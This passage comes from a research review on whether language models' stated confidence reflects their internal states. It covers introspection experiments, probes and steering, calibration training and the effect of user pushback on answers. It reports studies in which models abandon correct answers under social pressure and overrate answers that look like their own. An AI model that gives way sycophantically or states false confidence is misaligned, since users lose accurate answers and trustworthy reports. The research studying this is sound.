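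They applied this standard to a model's temperature setting, which controls how varied its sampled text is. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models that were given the same prompt and sentence, and neither group did better than guessing.

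### Models that predict their own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict properties of its own replies, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first. If self-prediction relied only on the training examples, neither model should have had a consistent advantage in predicting the first.

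Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Extra examples of Llama's behaviour didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. After further training that changed GPT-4o's behaviour but contained no questions about itself, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

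This is good evidence of privileged access, but to something simple. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then reports its second character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would count as privileged access, but point out that it requires no second-order computation.

Self-simulation also doesn't extend easily to confidence. A model can find the second character of its reply by simulating the reply, but whether the reply is true depends on facts outside the model. In a test closer to confidence, Binder and colleagues asked whether Llama would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did so 76.5% of the time, so Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting itself. Before models were trained to predict their own behaviour, they did so about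 as well as always guessing the most common response would.

### What a classifier can guess from the input

Other apparent successes look weaker when researchers compare the model fairly with an outside predictor. Singh and colleagues re-examined two studies in which models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels computed from their own activations.

In one study, the prompt contradicted a fact that the model had stored, for example by stating that Fiat manufactured a car made by Nissan. Models had to predict labels that recorded, in three levels, how strongly "Nissan" or "Fiat" showed up in their activations. They did better than chance, which looks like introspection on the strength of a belief. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only two names from each question, as represented before the model does any processing. On a test set with equal numbers of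 each label, where guessing gives 33%, the models were right 39% to 47% of the time and the classifiers 48% to 54%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are.

In the other study, the labels came from activations on short descriptions of right and wrong behaviour. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label. The models had probably been using the text, as any reader could. These controls remove two reasons for thinking that models have privileged access, though they don't prove that models lack it.

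### Whose activations predict a model's errors best?

None of those experiments measured whether an answer was correct, which is what a confidence tag is supposed to indicate. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether models have privileged access to the correctness of their own answers. The study used three open models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which test factual recall, and from MATH and GSM1K, which test mathematics.

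The researchers recorded each model's activations at the end of each question, before the model began its answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then trained other probes to predict the same model's success from other models' activations on the same question. One of these probes used an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers and doesn't answer questions. If a model has private information about its own correctness, the probe trained on its own activations should predict its success more accurately than the others.

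The probes predicted correctness, so activations contain relevant information, but most of that information was also available from other models. On the full test sets, probes trained on other models' activations matched the model's own probe for all three models on mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions, where Gemma was the exception. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' correctness, so its advantage may reflect better representations of the questions rather than special access to its own certainty.

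Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had already reached a similar result. They trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer a general-knowledge question correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same prediction about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. These figures alone are weak evidence. Llama answered an average of 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate.

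Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real effect. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that could predict perfectly from Gemma's activations whether Gemma would be right, but had no information specific to Llama, would still be correct about Llama on about 80 of 100 factual questions and wrong on the other 20. A probe with modest but real private information about Llama might do no better overall.

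The researchers therefore scored the same probes only on questions where the two models' results differed. On factual recall, the model's own probe now outperformed the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. It still had no advantage on mathematics, and on GSM1K the outside probes often did better.

The factual advantage was also absent in the network's early layers. It appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through and then grew, which would fit a signal that builds up as the model retrieves a fact from memory. This helps explain the difference between factual questions and mathematics. Models store different facts, so whether a model recalls an answer depends partly on the model, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself, which every model can read.

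On this evidence, the private signal is real but small. In a follow-up, the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B as another outside source. The original models' gains on factual questions then ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, and two of the nine were no longer statistically significant. The largest gain was Gemma's on TriviaQA, where the published figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outside probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. Picking the best layer instead of averaging over layers raised that gain to 0.081. Even then, on the disputed questions, Gemma's own probe ranked right answers above wrong ones only slightly more often than chance.

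Scoring only the questions where the models disagree also puts the outside probes at a disadvantage. Anything they have learned about the other model's success pushes their predictions in the wrong direction on these questions, so part of the measured gain may come from the outside probes doing worse than usual. The gain still suggests that model-specific information exists, since a probe with only general information about the question would not have this disadvantage. But it probably overstates how much a model's own activations add in ordinary use, where the models agree on most questions.

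None of these studies tested data extraction. The trial program reads the dose from the page rather than recalling it from memory. Any model that reads the page can also see what makes the dose hard to extract, such as a bad scan or two doses in one table. Extraction therefore looks more like the mathematics case, and the model probably has little private information to report in a tag.

### From internal state to written report

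A probe reads activations directly, whereas a tag is text that the model generates. Information in the activations may never reach that text.

The most striking evidence that information about a model's internal state can reach its text comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, altered the activations of the company's Claude models and asked whether they noticed. To get the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations after "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and added the pattern to its activations on some trials but changed nothing on others.

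At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected that a concept had been injected and named it on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. On the successful trials, it reported the injection before it had written the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

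In most trials, the model didn't accurately report the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the text, but the model denied detecting it. Lindsey also acknowledges that the experiments don't directly demonstrate the second-order part of introspection.

Singh and colleagues added a condition called "gaslight", in which they left the activations unchanged and used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by the word. A model that monitors its activations for tampering should distinguish this from an injection, but one that only detects that something is unusual might not.

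When Gemma-3-27B could choose only between "injection" and "no injection", it reported an injection in none of the untouched trials, 11% of the real injections and 49% of the gaslight trials. The researchers then offered prompt manipulation as a third answer, but the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from a real injection. With one wording of the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B classed real injections as injections 40% of the time and as prompt manipulation 38% of the time. It classed only 17% of gaslight trials as injections, so its answers carried some information, but they were far from dependable. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) similarly argues that models can notice an anomaly without being able to identify the injected concept.

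Singh and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so their results don't show that Opus 4.1 would make the same mistake. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could often copy out a sentence correctly and also name a concept injected while they read it, which suggests some ability to distinguish text from injected concepts. But the gaslight result shows that a model can pass the original test without detecting tampering as such.

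Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, took a larger set of measurements on open models and found almost no link between their internal states and their reports. Ferrara altered the activations of eight models and compared their answers with those from unaltered runs. Across the main set of trials, the models' reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is about chance. In the two models that Ferrara examined most closely, probes detected the same alterations with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the information was present in the models but not reflected in their answers.

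Ferrara found that Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but reported lower confidence in it when the model's activations had been altered. The confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. A confidence tag can therefore carry information about the model's state that the answer itself does not. However, the lower confidence may only reflect general disruption, and an artificial change to the activations is different from an error such as a wrong dose.

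Token probability is a more natural candidate for what a tag might report. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether 21 open models could report on their own probabilities. For pairs of sentences that differed in a small point of grammar, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. If a model had special access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. The test concerned grammar, not the truth of an answer, but it gives no support to the idea that a written "0.95" reports the model's own token probability.

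Models can develop the ability to report accurately on their own internal states. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, such as how much a character cares about the noise of a washing machine. They never trained it to describe those preferences. Early on, the model's choices already followed the preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions matched its choices only weakly (0.25). Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can perform a task well for some time before it can report accurately on how it does so. The researchers also compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they described them. In the more accurate models, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more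 with those that mattered for describing, with a similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the less accurate models.

### Certain and wrong

A tag can report an internal state accurately and still mislead, as with the wrong dose that had a token probability of 0.99. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines which internal signals confidence follows in ten open models. The models estimated their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Without training, their stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, with confidence read from a probe inside the model instead of from its statements.

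What the trained confidence measured depended on the question. Close to the training material, it followed accuracy. Further away, it followed output consistency, which is how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. For a question with *M* options, Yax and colleagues define it as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability.

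Suppose the trial program has four candidate doses and puts 97% of its probability on the comparison drug's dose and 1% on each of the others, including the right one. Its consistency is about 0.88, so a tag based on consistency would be high, but the record would almost certainly be wrong.

Yax and colleagues found that, on medical topics outside its training set, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. Consistency is still a fair guide to accuracy for a competent model, because such a model is usually consistent when it is right. But it can't expose the errors a model would make every time, which are the ones a reviewer most needs help finding.

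### Useful tags without introspection

Models may therefore have some private information about whether their answers are correct, at least for remembered facts, and still write confidence tags that nobody should trust without testing. A tag can also be well calibrated without any inside information, as with the rule based on scan quality.

Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which questions eight different models had answered correctly. Its average AUROC for predicting their correctness was 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's records. On general-knowledge questions, its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of the much larger Llama3-70B's own confidence scores. Xiao and colleagues conclude that reliable confidence estimation is a skill models learn from a history of right and wrong answers and doesn't depend on introspection.

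For the trial program, this means that filling in a record doesn't make a model better at grading it. When Xiao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B both the questions and the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject, which mattered more than having produced the answers.

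## How a model produces a confidence number

In 2026, three research groups studied the computation that produces a model's stated confidence, and they seem to disagree about it. One describes it as an assessment of the finished answer. Another finds that stated confidence is almost unrelated to the model's chance of being right. The third finds a small set of components that raises confidence whether or not the answer is true.

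### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, it updates a list of activations for each token, using only the lists for that token and earlier ones. After the last layer, the list at the final token determines the probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts something, such as whether the answer is right. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a particular set of activations lies along it.

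A probe can't show whether the model uses the information, so researchers also change the activations and see how the output changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations, as in Lindsey's injection experiments. If adding a "high confidence" direction raises the tag, the activations there influence it. Patching copies activations from one run into another. Researchers often damage the input until a behaviour disappears, then restore the original activations in one place and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

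### A signal stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses these methods on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. It tests whether the model works out its confidence only when asked for it, or has already done so by the end of the answer.

The prompt showed Gemma a trivia question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to pick one of ten labels from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Gemma had to reply without reasoning first. It had answered 77.4% of the 7,858 questions correctly, and its labels had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71. When the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead, the ECE was 0.16 and the AUROC was 0.73.

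The line break comes before any mention of confidence. Later text can't affect earlier activations, so nothing the model computes at the line break can be a response to the request for a rating.

For the steering experiment, the researchers took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the two groups differed in confidence but not in accuracy. The difference between their average activations gave a confidence direction, which the researchers added to or subtracted from Gemma's activations while it rated other answers. Steering at the line break moved the ratings up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break, or at the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first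 word.

In the patching experiment, replacing the answer's tokens with averages from other questions lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none. Partial recovery is expected when the replacement still affects every other position, but the result doesn't rule out other routes by which the answer influences confidence.

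The line break might store only the answer's content, so the researchers also moved its activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and vice versa, without changing the text. As controls, they swapped activations between questions with similar confidence. Gemma's rating shifted towards the confidence of the question that supplied the activations, by more than it did in the control swaps.

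A final experiment blocked some token positions from attending to others, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon, just before the rating, from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from attending to the line break after the answer changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The model therefore seems to form a confidence signal as it finishes reading the answer, store it at the line break, and retrieve it when it writes the rating.

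The signal also contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the minimum, together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra information as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

Gemma's ratings contain information that token probability lacks, but some of it may have little to do with whether the answer is right. In the same experiment, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for Gemma's ratings.

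The main results held on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. They held less clearly in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, where erasing the line-break activations had no more effect than a control, apparently because the signal was also spread through the model's written reasoning.

The trial program puts its tag at the end of each record, so a similar signal could form once the values are complete. But the study's trivia answers were typically only a few tokens long, so it doesn't show whether one stored signal can reflect a single wrong dose among many correct values.

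### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared the signal for stated confidence with the signal for accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one prompt they asked the model only to solve a problem, and in another they asked it to estimate, without solving the problem, how likely it was to succeed. A joint prompt combined the two requests.

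Linear probes on a model's activations could predict both its stated confidence and its accuracy on each question, measured as the share of correct answers in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model examined in most detail, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions.

The researchers then compared the directions of the two probes using cosine similarity. For directions *u* and *v*,

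$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The value is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which is about as low as two random directions would usually score in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Two probes can have unrelated weights and still rely on overlapping information, so Miao and Ungar also extracted ten directions each for accuracy and confidence. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power. This makes an overlap unlikely, at least in information that a linear probe can detect.

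Miao and Ungar also found the directions another way, with less clear-cut results. They subtracted the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine similarity between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. With the joint prompt it was always negative, and fell as low as −0.63. The two methods don't have to agree, because a difference between averages includes everything that tends to vary with confidence, whereas a probe's weights can discount such features. "Nearly unrelated" therefore describes only the probe weights.

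Miao and Ungar call the reversal "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging it. But in their joint prompt the rating comes before the solution, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment therefore shows the effect of asking a model to do both tasks, which may differ from the effect of solving a problem and then rating the result.

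The researchers also used steering to improve the tags. A probe estimated the chance of success on each question, and they steered the model until its stated confidence matched that estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. Each result averages 50 ratings per question. The results show that the accuracy signal is good enough to be useful, but the steered tag mostly repeats the probe's estimate, which a developer who can read the activations could report directly.

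### Components that raise confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence in wrong answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then asked each model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one and measured how the model's preference for high numbers over low ones changed.

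They focused on cases where the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. They traced which components caused the drop and found a circuit, a small set of connected components that together produce a behaviour. In Qwen, 3,000 of 527,743 connections reproduced at least 70% of the preference for high numbers. Removing those connections eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across different question sets.

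A control experiment suggests that this circuit responds to whether the model's own answer is present more than to whether the answer is true. Replacing the model's wrong answer with the correct one lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.50 points on the researchers' scale. A plausible but wrong answer lowered it by 7.71 points, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.68. This fits the finding of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that models give higher ratings to answers that appear to be their own.

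Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which the truth lowered confidence, so they were unlikely to find a circuit that raises confidence in true answers. When they examined cases in which the truth raised confidence, they found a different circuit, which shared none of the first one's top ten components. As they acknowledge, the first circuit is therefore one part of how these models produce a confidence number.

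### Whether the findings conflict

| Study | Main models | When the model gives its rating | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | After a finished answer | The model stores a confidence signal just after the answer |
| Miao and Ungar | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters | Before any answer | Accuracy and stated confidence have nearly unrelated directions |
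| Zhao and colleagues | Two models of 3 billion parameters | After a finished answer | A small circuit raises confidence in the model's own answer |

Much of the disagreement between Kumaran and colleagues and Miao and Ungar comes from the prompts. Miao and Ungar's prompts contained no answer, so there was no position just after the answer where a signal could form. They studied the model's forecast of success on a question, which may depend on different information from a rating of a particular answer. Model size is a weaker explanation, because both groups studied a version of Qwen 2.5 7B.

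They also measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues traced where the rating comes from, and a model can store and retrieve a rating that is only loosely related to accuracy. An AUROC of 0.71 is consistent with a signal that contains some information about correctness but also depends a good deal on other factors.

The findings of Kumaran and colleagues and those of Zhao and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because both groups studied ratings of finished answers. Kumaran and colleagues describe an evaluation of the answer's quality, while Zhao and colleagues describe a circuit that hardly responds to whether the answer is true. Both could be right if the rating combines a limited assessment of the answer with a general bias towards high numbers. That would explain why tags can rank answers better than chance and still be far too high. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed,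 because no group has run all three analyses on the same model with the same prompt.

The timing may also depend on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes models trained to predict news events. When the researchers made a model answer before reasoning, they could largely recover the answer and confidence it would later give. Much of the model's confidence was therefore set before the reasoning began, so it can't have come from checking the finished argument.

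### Training a model to state its confidence

If a model's activations contain useful information that the tag leaves out, training might teach the model to include it. Lin and colleagues had some success with this on GPT-3, and later attempts show that the results depend heavily on the training examples.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried a similar approach on Gemma 3 4B and published the plan before running the test. Before training, 97.7% of the model's tags were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set the target tag by the number of correct answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was right.

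The training failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets, so the model could do well in training by always writing 95%.

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now used two tags almost exclusively. Answers tagged 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those tagged 5% were right 22.3% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was still only 49.7%. The improvement also comes from a single exploratory run that wasn't in the original plan. A probe on the untrained model's activations reached an AUROC of 0.837, so even the successful training left some available information out of the tag.

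*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a sampling method that avoids this problem. The researchers removed some of the questions that the model answered the same way every time, so that questions it answered less consistently made up more of the training set.

Reinforcement learning takes another approach: the model generates its own answers and tags, and receives a reward for each. A common reward is

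$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for the tag is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. In principle, then, the model earns most by stating the true probability.

In practice, the model only gets feedback on tags that it actually writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that three open models put fewer than 5% of their tags below 0.5 before this training. The pressure to use tag value *i* more often is

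$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where *η<sub>i</sub>* is the model's internal score for that tag, *π<sub>i</sub>* the probability of writing it, *u<sub>i</sub>* its average reward and *J* the average over all tags. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 on 99.9% of attempts and 0.30 on the rest. The pressure towards 0.30 is then about 0.0004. If the model wrote each tag half the time, it would be 0.106, or 250 times as strong. A model that almost never expresses doubt therefore learns very slowly to express it.

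The researchers' remedy was a first stage of supervised training on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems:

| Training for confidence | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Balanced examples only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
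| Reinforcement learning only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Training clearly improved the confidence tags, and combining the training methods worked best. On mathematics, the tags became useful for sorting answers. On other subjects, calibration improved a lot, but the ranking score rose only from 0.657 to 0.713. Supervised training alone made ranking on those subjects worse.

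The format of the tag mattered too. With both stages of training, the labels "low", "medium" and "high" gave an AUROC of 0.796 on mathematics, compared with 0.863 for probabilities to two decimal places. Its position may matter as well. *CALIBER*, which trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, reports that tags placed before the reasoning received a weak training signal and collapsed to a handful of values.

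### Confident errors after training

The drop in performance on other subjects fits Yax and colleagues' finding that confidence tracks accuracy near the training material but tracks consistency further away.

Yax and colleagues trained the models on science, medicine or arithmetic and tested them on held-out topics. The held-out arithmetic was very similar to the training problems, and Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on it correlated almost perfectly with accuracy (0.99). On the less familiar held-out medical topics, its confidence never went below 25%, the chance of guessing right among four options, although it got many questions wrong nearly every time. Across 38,581 individual test questions, confidence shifted gradually from the first pattern to the second as distance from the training set grew.

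The consistency signal appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects. Accuracy tracking came later and did not carry over, which suggests that the models had learned how well they did on particular kinds of question. Yax and colleagues argue that a model's false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones, so some confident errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. If a developer trained the trial program's tag on reports of drug trials and then ran it on reports of surgery, the tag might flag records where the model's answers vary but would probably miss those that the model misunderstands in the same way each time.

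These results came from a probe, and a written confidence tag might do worse. The comparison with the untrained models' written estimates therefore combines the effect of training with that of switching to a probe. The training also left the adapted network unable to answer questions, so the original model had to supply the answers.

Training for other purposes can also change confidence scores. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 kinds of score on six models and three datasets before and after ordinary fine-tuning. A score's quality could change substantially from one pass through the training data to the next. A developer who fine-tunes the trial program to extract doses more accurately therefore has to test its tags again, even if the fine-tuning didn't train the tags.

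### From small open models to frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Researchers outside the leading AI companies can't probe or steer the most capable closed models because they can't access the activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* found that probes were better calibrated than stated confidence in an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model and in two larger open models, so the gap isn't limited to the smallest models. Miao and Ungar leave open whether the separate directions they found also exist in larger models.

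Some failures of small models don't apply to the best ones. Gemma 3 4B put nearly all its tags at the top of the scale, whereas the strongest models in ConfidenceBench did far better than they would have by giving every answer the same tag. However, Cacioli reports that stated confidence from seven frontier models failed an earlier validity test. Frontier models also tend to reason at length before answering, and results from Magistral suggest that their confidence signals may be spread more widely than Gemma's.

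The lessons about training probably apply to more models than the details of layers and circuits do. A model of any size needs examples of low confidence to learn when to express it. The argument about firmly held false beliefs doesn't depend on size either, although a more capable model should have fewer of them.

A developer who uses a closed model can't make most of these repairs, because steering requires access to activations and retraining requires the supplier's permission. This may not matter much for calibration alone. When Zhao and colleagues compared their interventions with Platt scaling, a simple curve fitted to checked answers, the curve had the lower ECE in all four comparisons. On one question set, it cut Llama's ECE from 0.568 to 0.008. Platt scaling also works on closed models, but it can't improve the ranking.

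## What social pressure does to answers and stated confidence

In nearly all the tests described so far, nobody disputed the model's answer, but real users do. A reviewer who doubts a dose in one of the trial program's records might type "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong", and the model then writes a second answer, often with a second confidence tag. Some models keep nearly all their right answers when challenged and others abandon most of them, but the tag is a poor guide to whether a right answer was kept or abandoned.

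### Pressure and evidence

Social pressure is anything a user writes that pushes a model to change its answer without giving information about whether the answer is right. It can be doubt ("Are you sure?"), flat contradiction ("You are wrong!"), claimed authority ("I'm a pharmacist, and that dose is wrong") or peer consensus ("Most people disagree with that answer"). *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) also tested an emotional appeal, in which the user says it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered.

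A remark is evidence against an answer if people are more likely to make it when the answer is wrong than when it is right. "You copied the comparison drug's dose; see the methods section" is evidence, and the model can check it against the report. Whether a remark is evidence can also depend on who makes it. If a user claims to be a pharmacist, their opinion deserves some weight if the claim is true. "Are you sure?" is informative from a reviewer who asks only after spotting a problem, but not from one who asks after every record. Most of the experiments below challenge right and wrong answers alike, so in those experiments the challenge itself is not evidence of an error.

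### How far disagreement should move a model

Disagreement from a source of known accuracy is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Suppose the trial program has to choose between two doses, A and B, and is 75% sure of B. A second reader, who is right 70% of the time, picks A. That reader would pick A 30% of the time if B were right and 70% of the time if A were right, so

$$P(B \mid \text{reader picks } A) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.30}{0.75 \times 0.30 + 0.25 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.225}{0.400} \approx 0.56$$

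The program's confidence in B should fall by 19 points, but the program should still answer B. If the reader had picked B, confidence should have risen to 87.5%. With two options, the program should switch only if the reader's accuracy is higher than the program's confidence, and a reader that is right half the time should have no effect. The formula assumes that the reader's mistakes are independent of the program's, which is doubtful when both are models trained on similar data.

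In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this benchmark. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt then gave advice from "another LLM" with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could choose whether it agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed or gave no opinion. They could also show Gemma its first answer or replace it with "xx".

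They read confidence from the token probabilities of the two option letters, rescaled to match accuracy, instead of asking for stated confidence.

Overall, Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice disagreed with its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the first answer was visible and the advice agreed or was blank, Gemma never changed it.

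The table gives Gemma's average confidence in its first answer minus the confidence that Bayes' rule would give:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agrees | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | +0.086 |

Seeing its own answer made the model 21 points too confident, although it had learned nothing new. Opposing advice lowered its confidence too much. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, compared with 1.095 times for supporting advice. When the answer was shown, the ratio for opposing advice was still 2.0 after correcting for the boost from seeing the answer. At a ratio of 2.58, confidence in B in the example above would fall from 75% to about 27% instead of 56%, and the program would switch away from B when it should have kept it.

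Gemma gave way too easily. When its first answer was hidden, it switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.77, even though the prompt described the source as 50% accurate and explained that this was random chance. For sources described as 60% and 70% accurate, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96. The three thresholds should have matched the sources' stated accuracies of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70.

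How often the model changes a visible answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it about as often as when the answer was hidden (33.2% against 31.3%). This fits what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found earlier, that models rate an answer higher when it appears in their own turn. In a test where the model had to pick the even number out of two, it changed its visible first answer 8.8% of the time, but 74.5% of the time when the researchers had secretly replaced that answer with the wrong one, so the effect isn't explained by the model merely copying the answer it sees.

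GPT-4o showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to visible answers, but the researchers couldn't read its token probabilities. They suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but note that simple agreeableness should also have inflated the effect of supporting advice.

### Capitulation and correction

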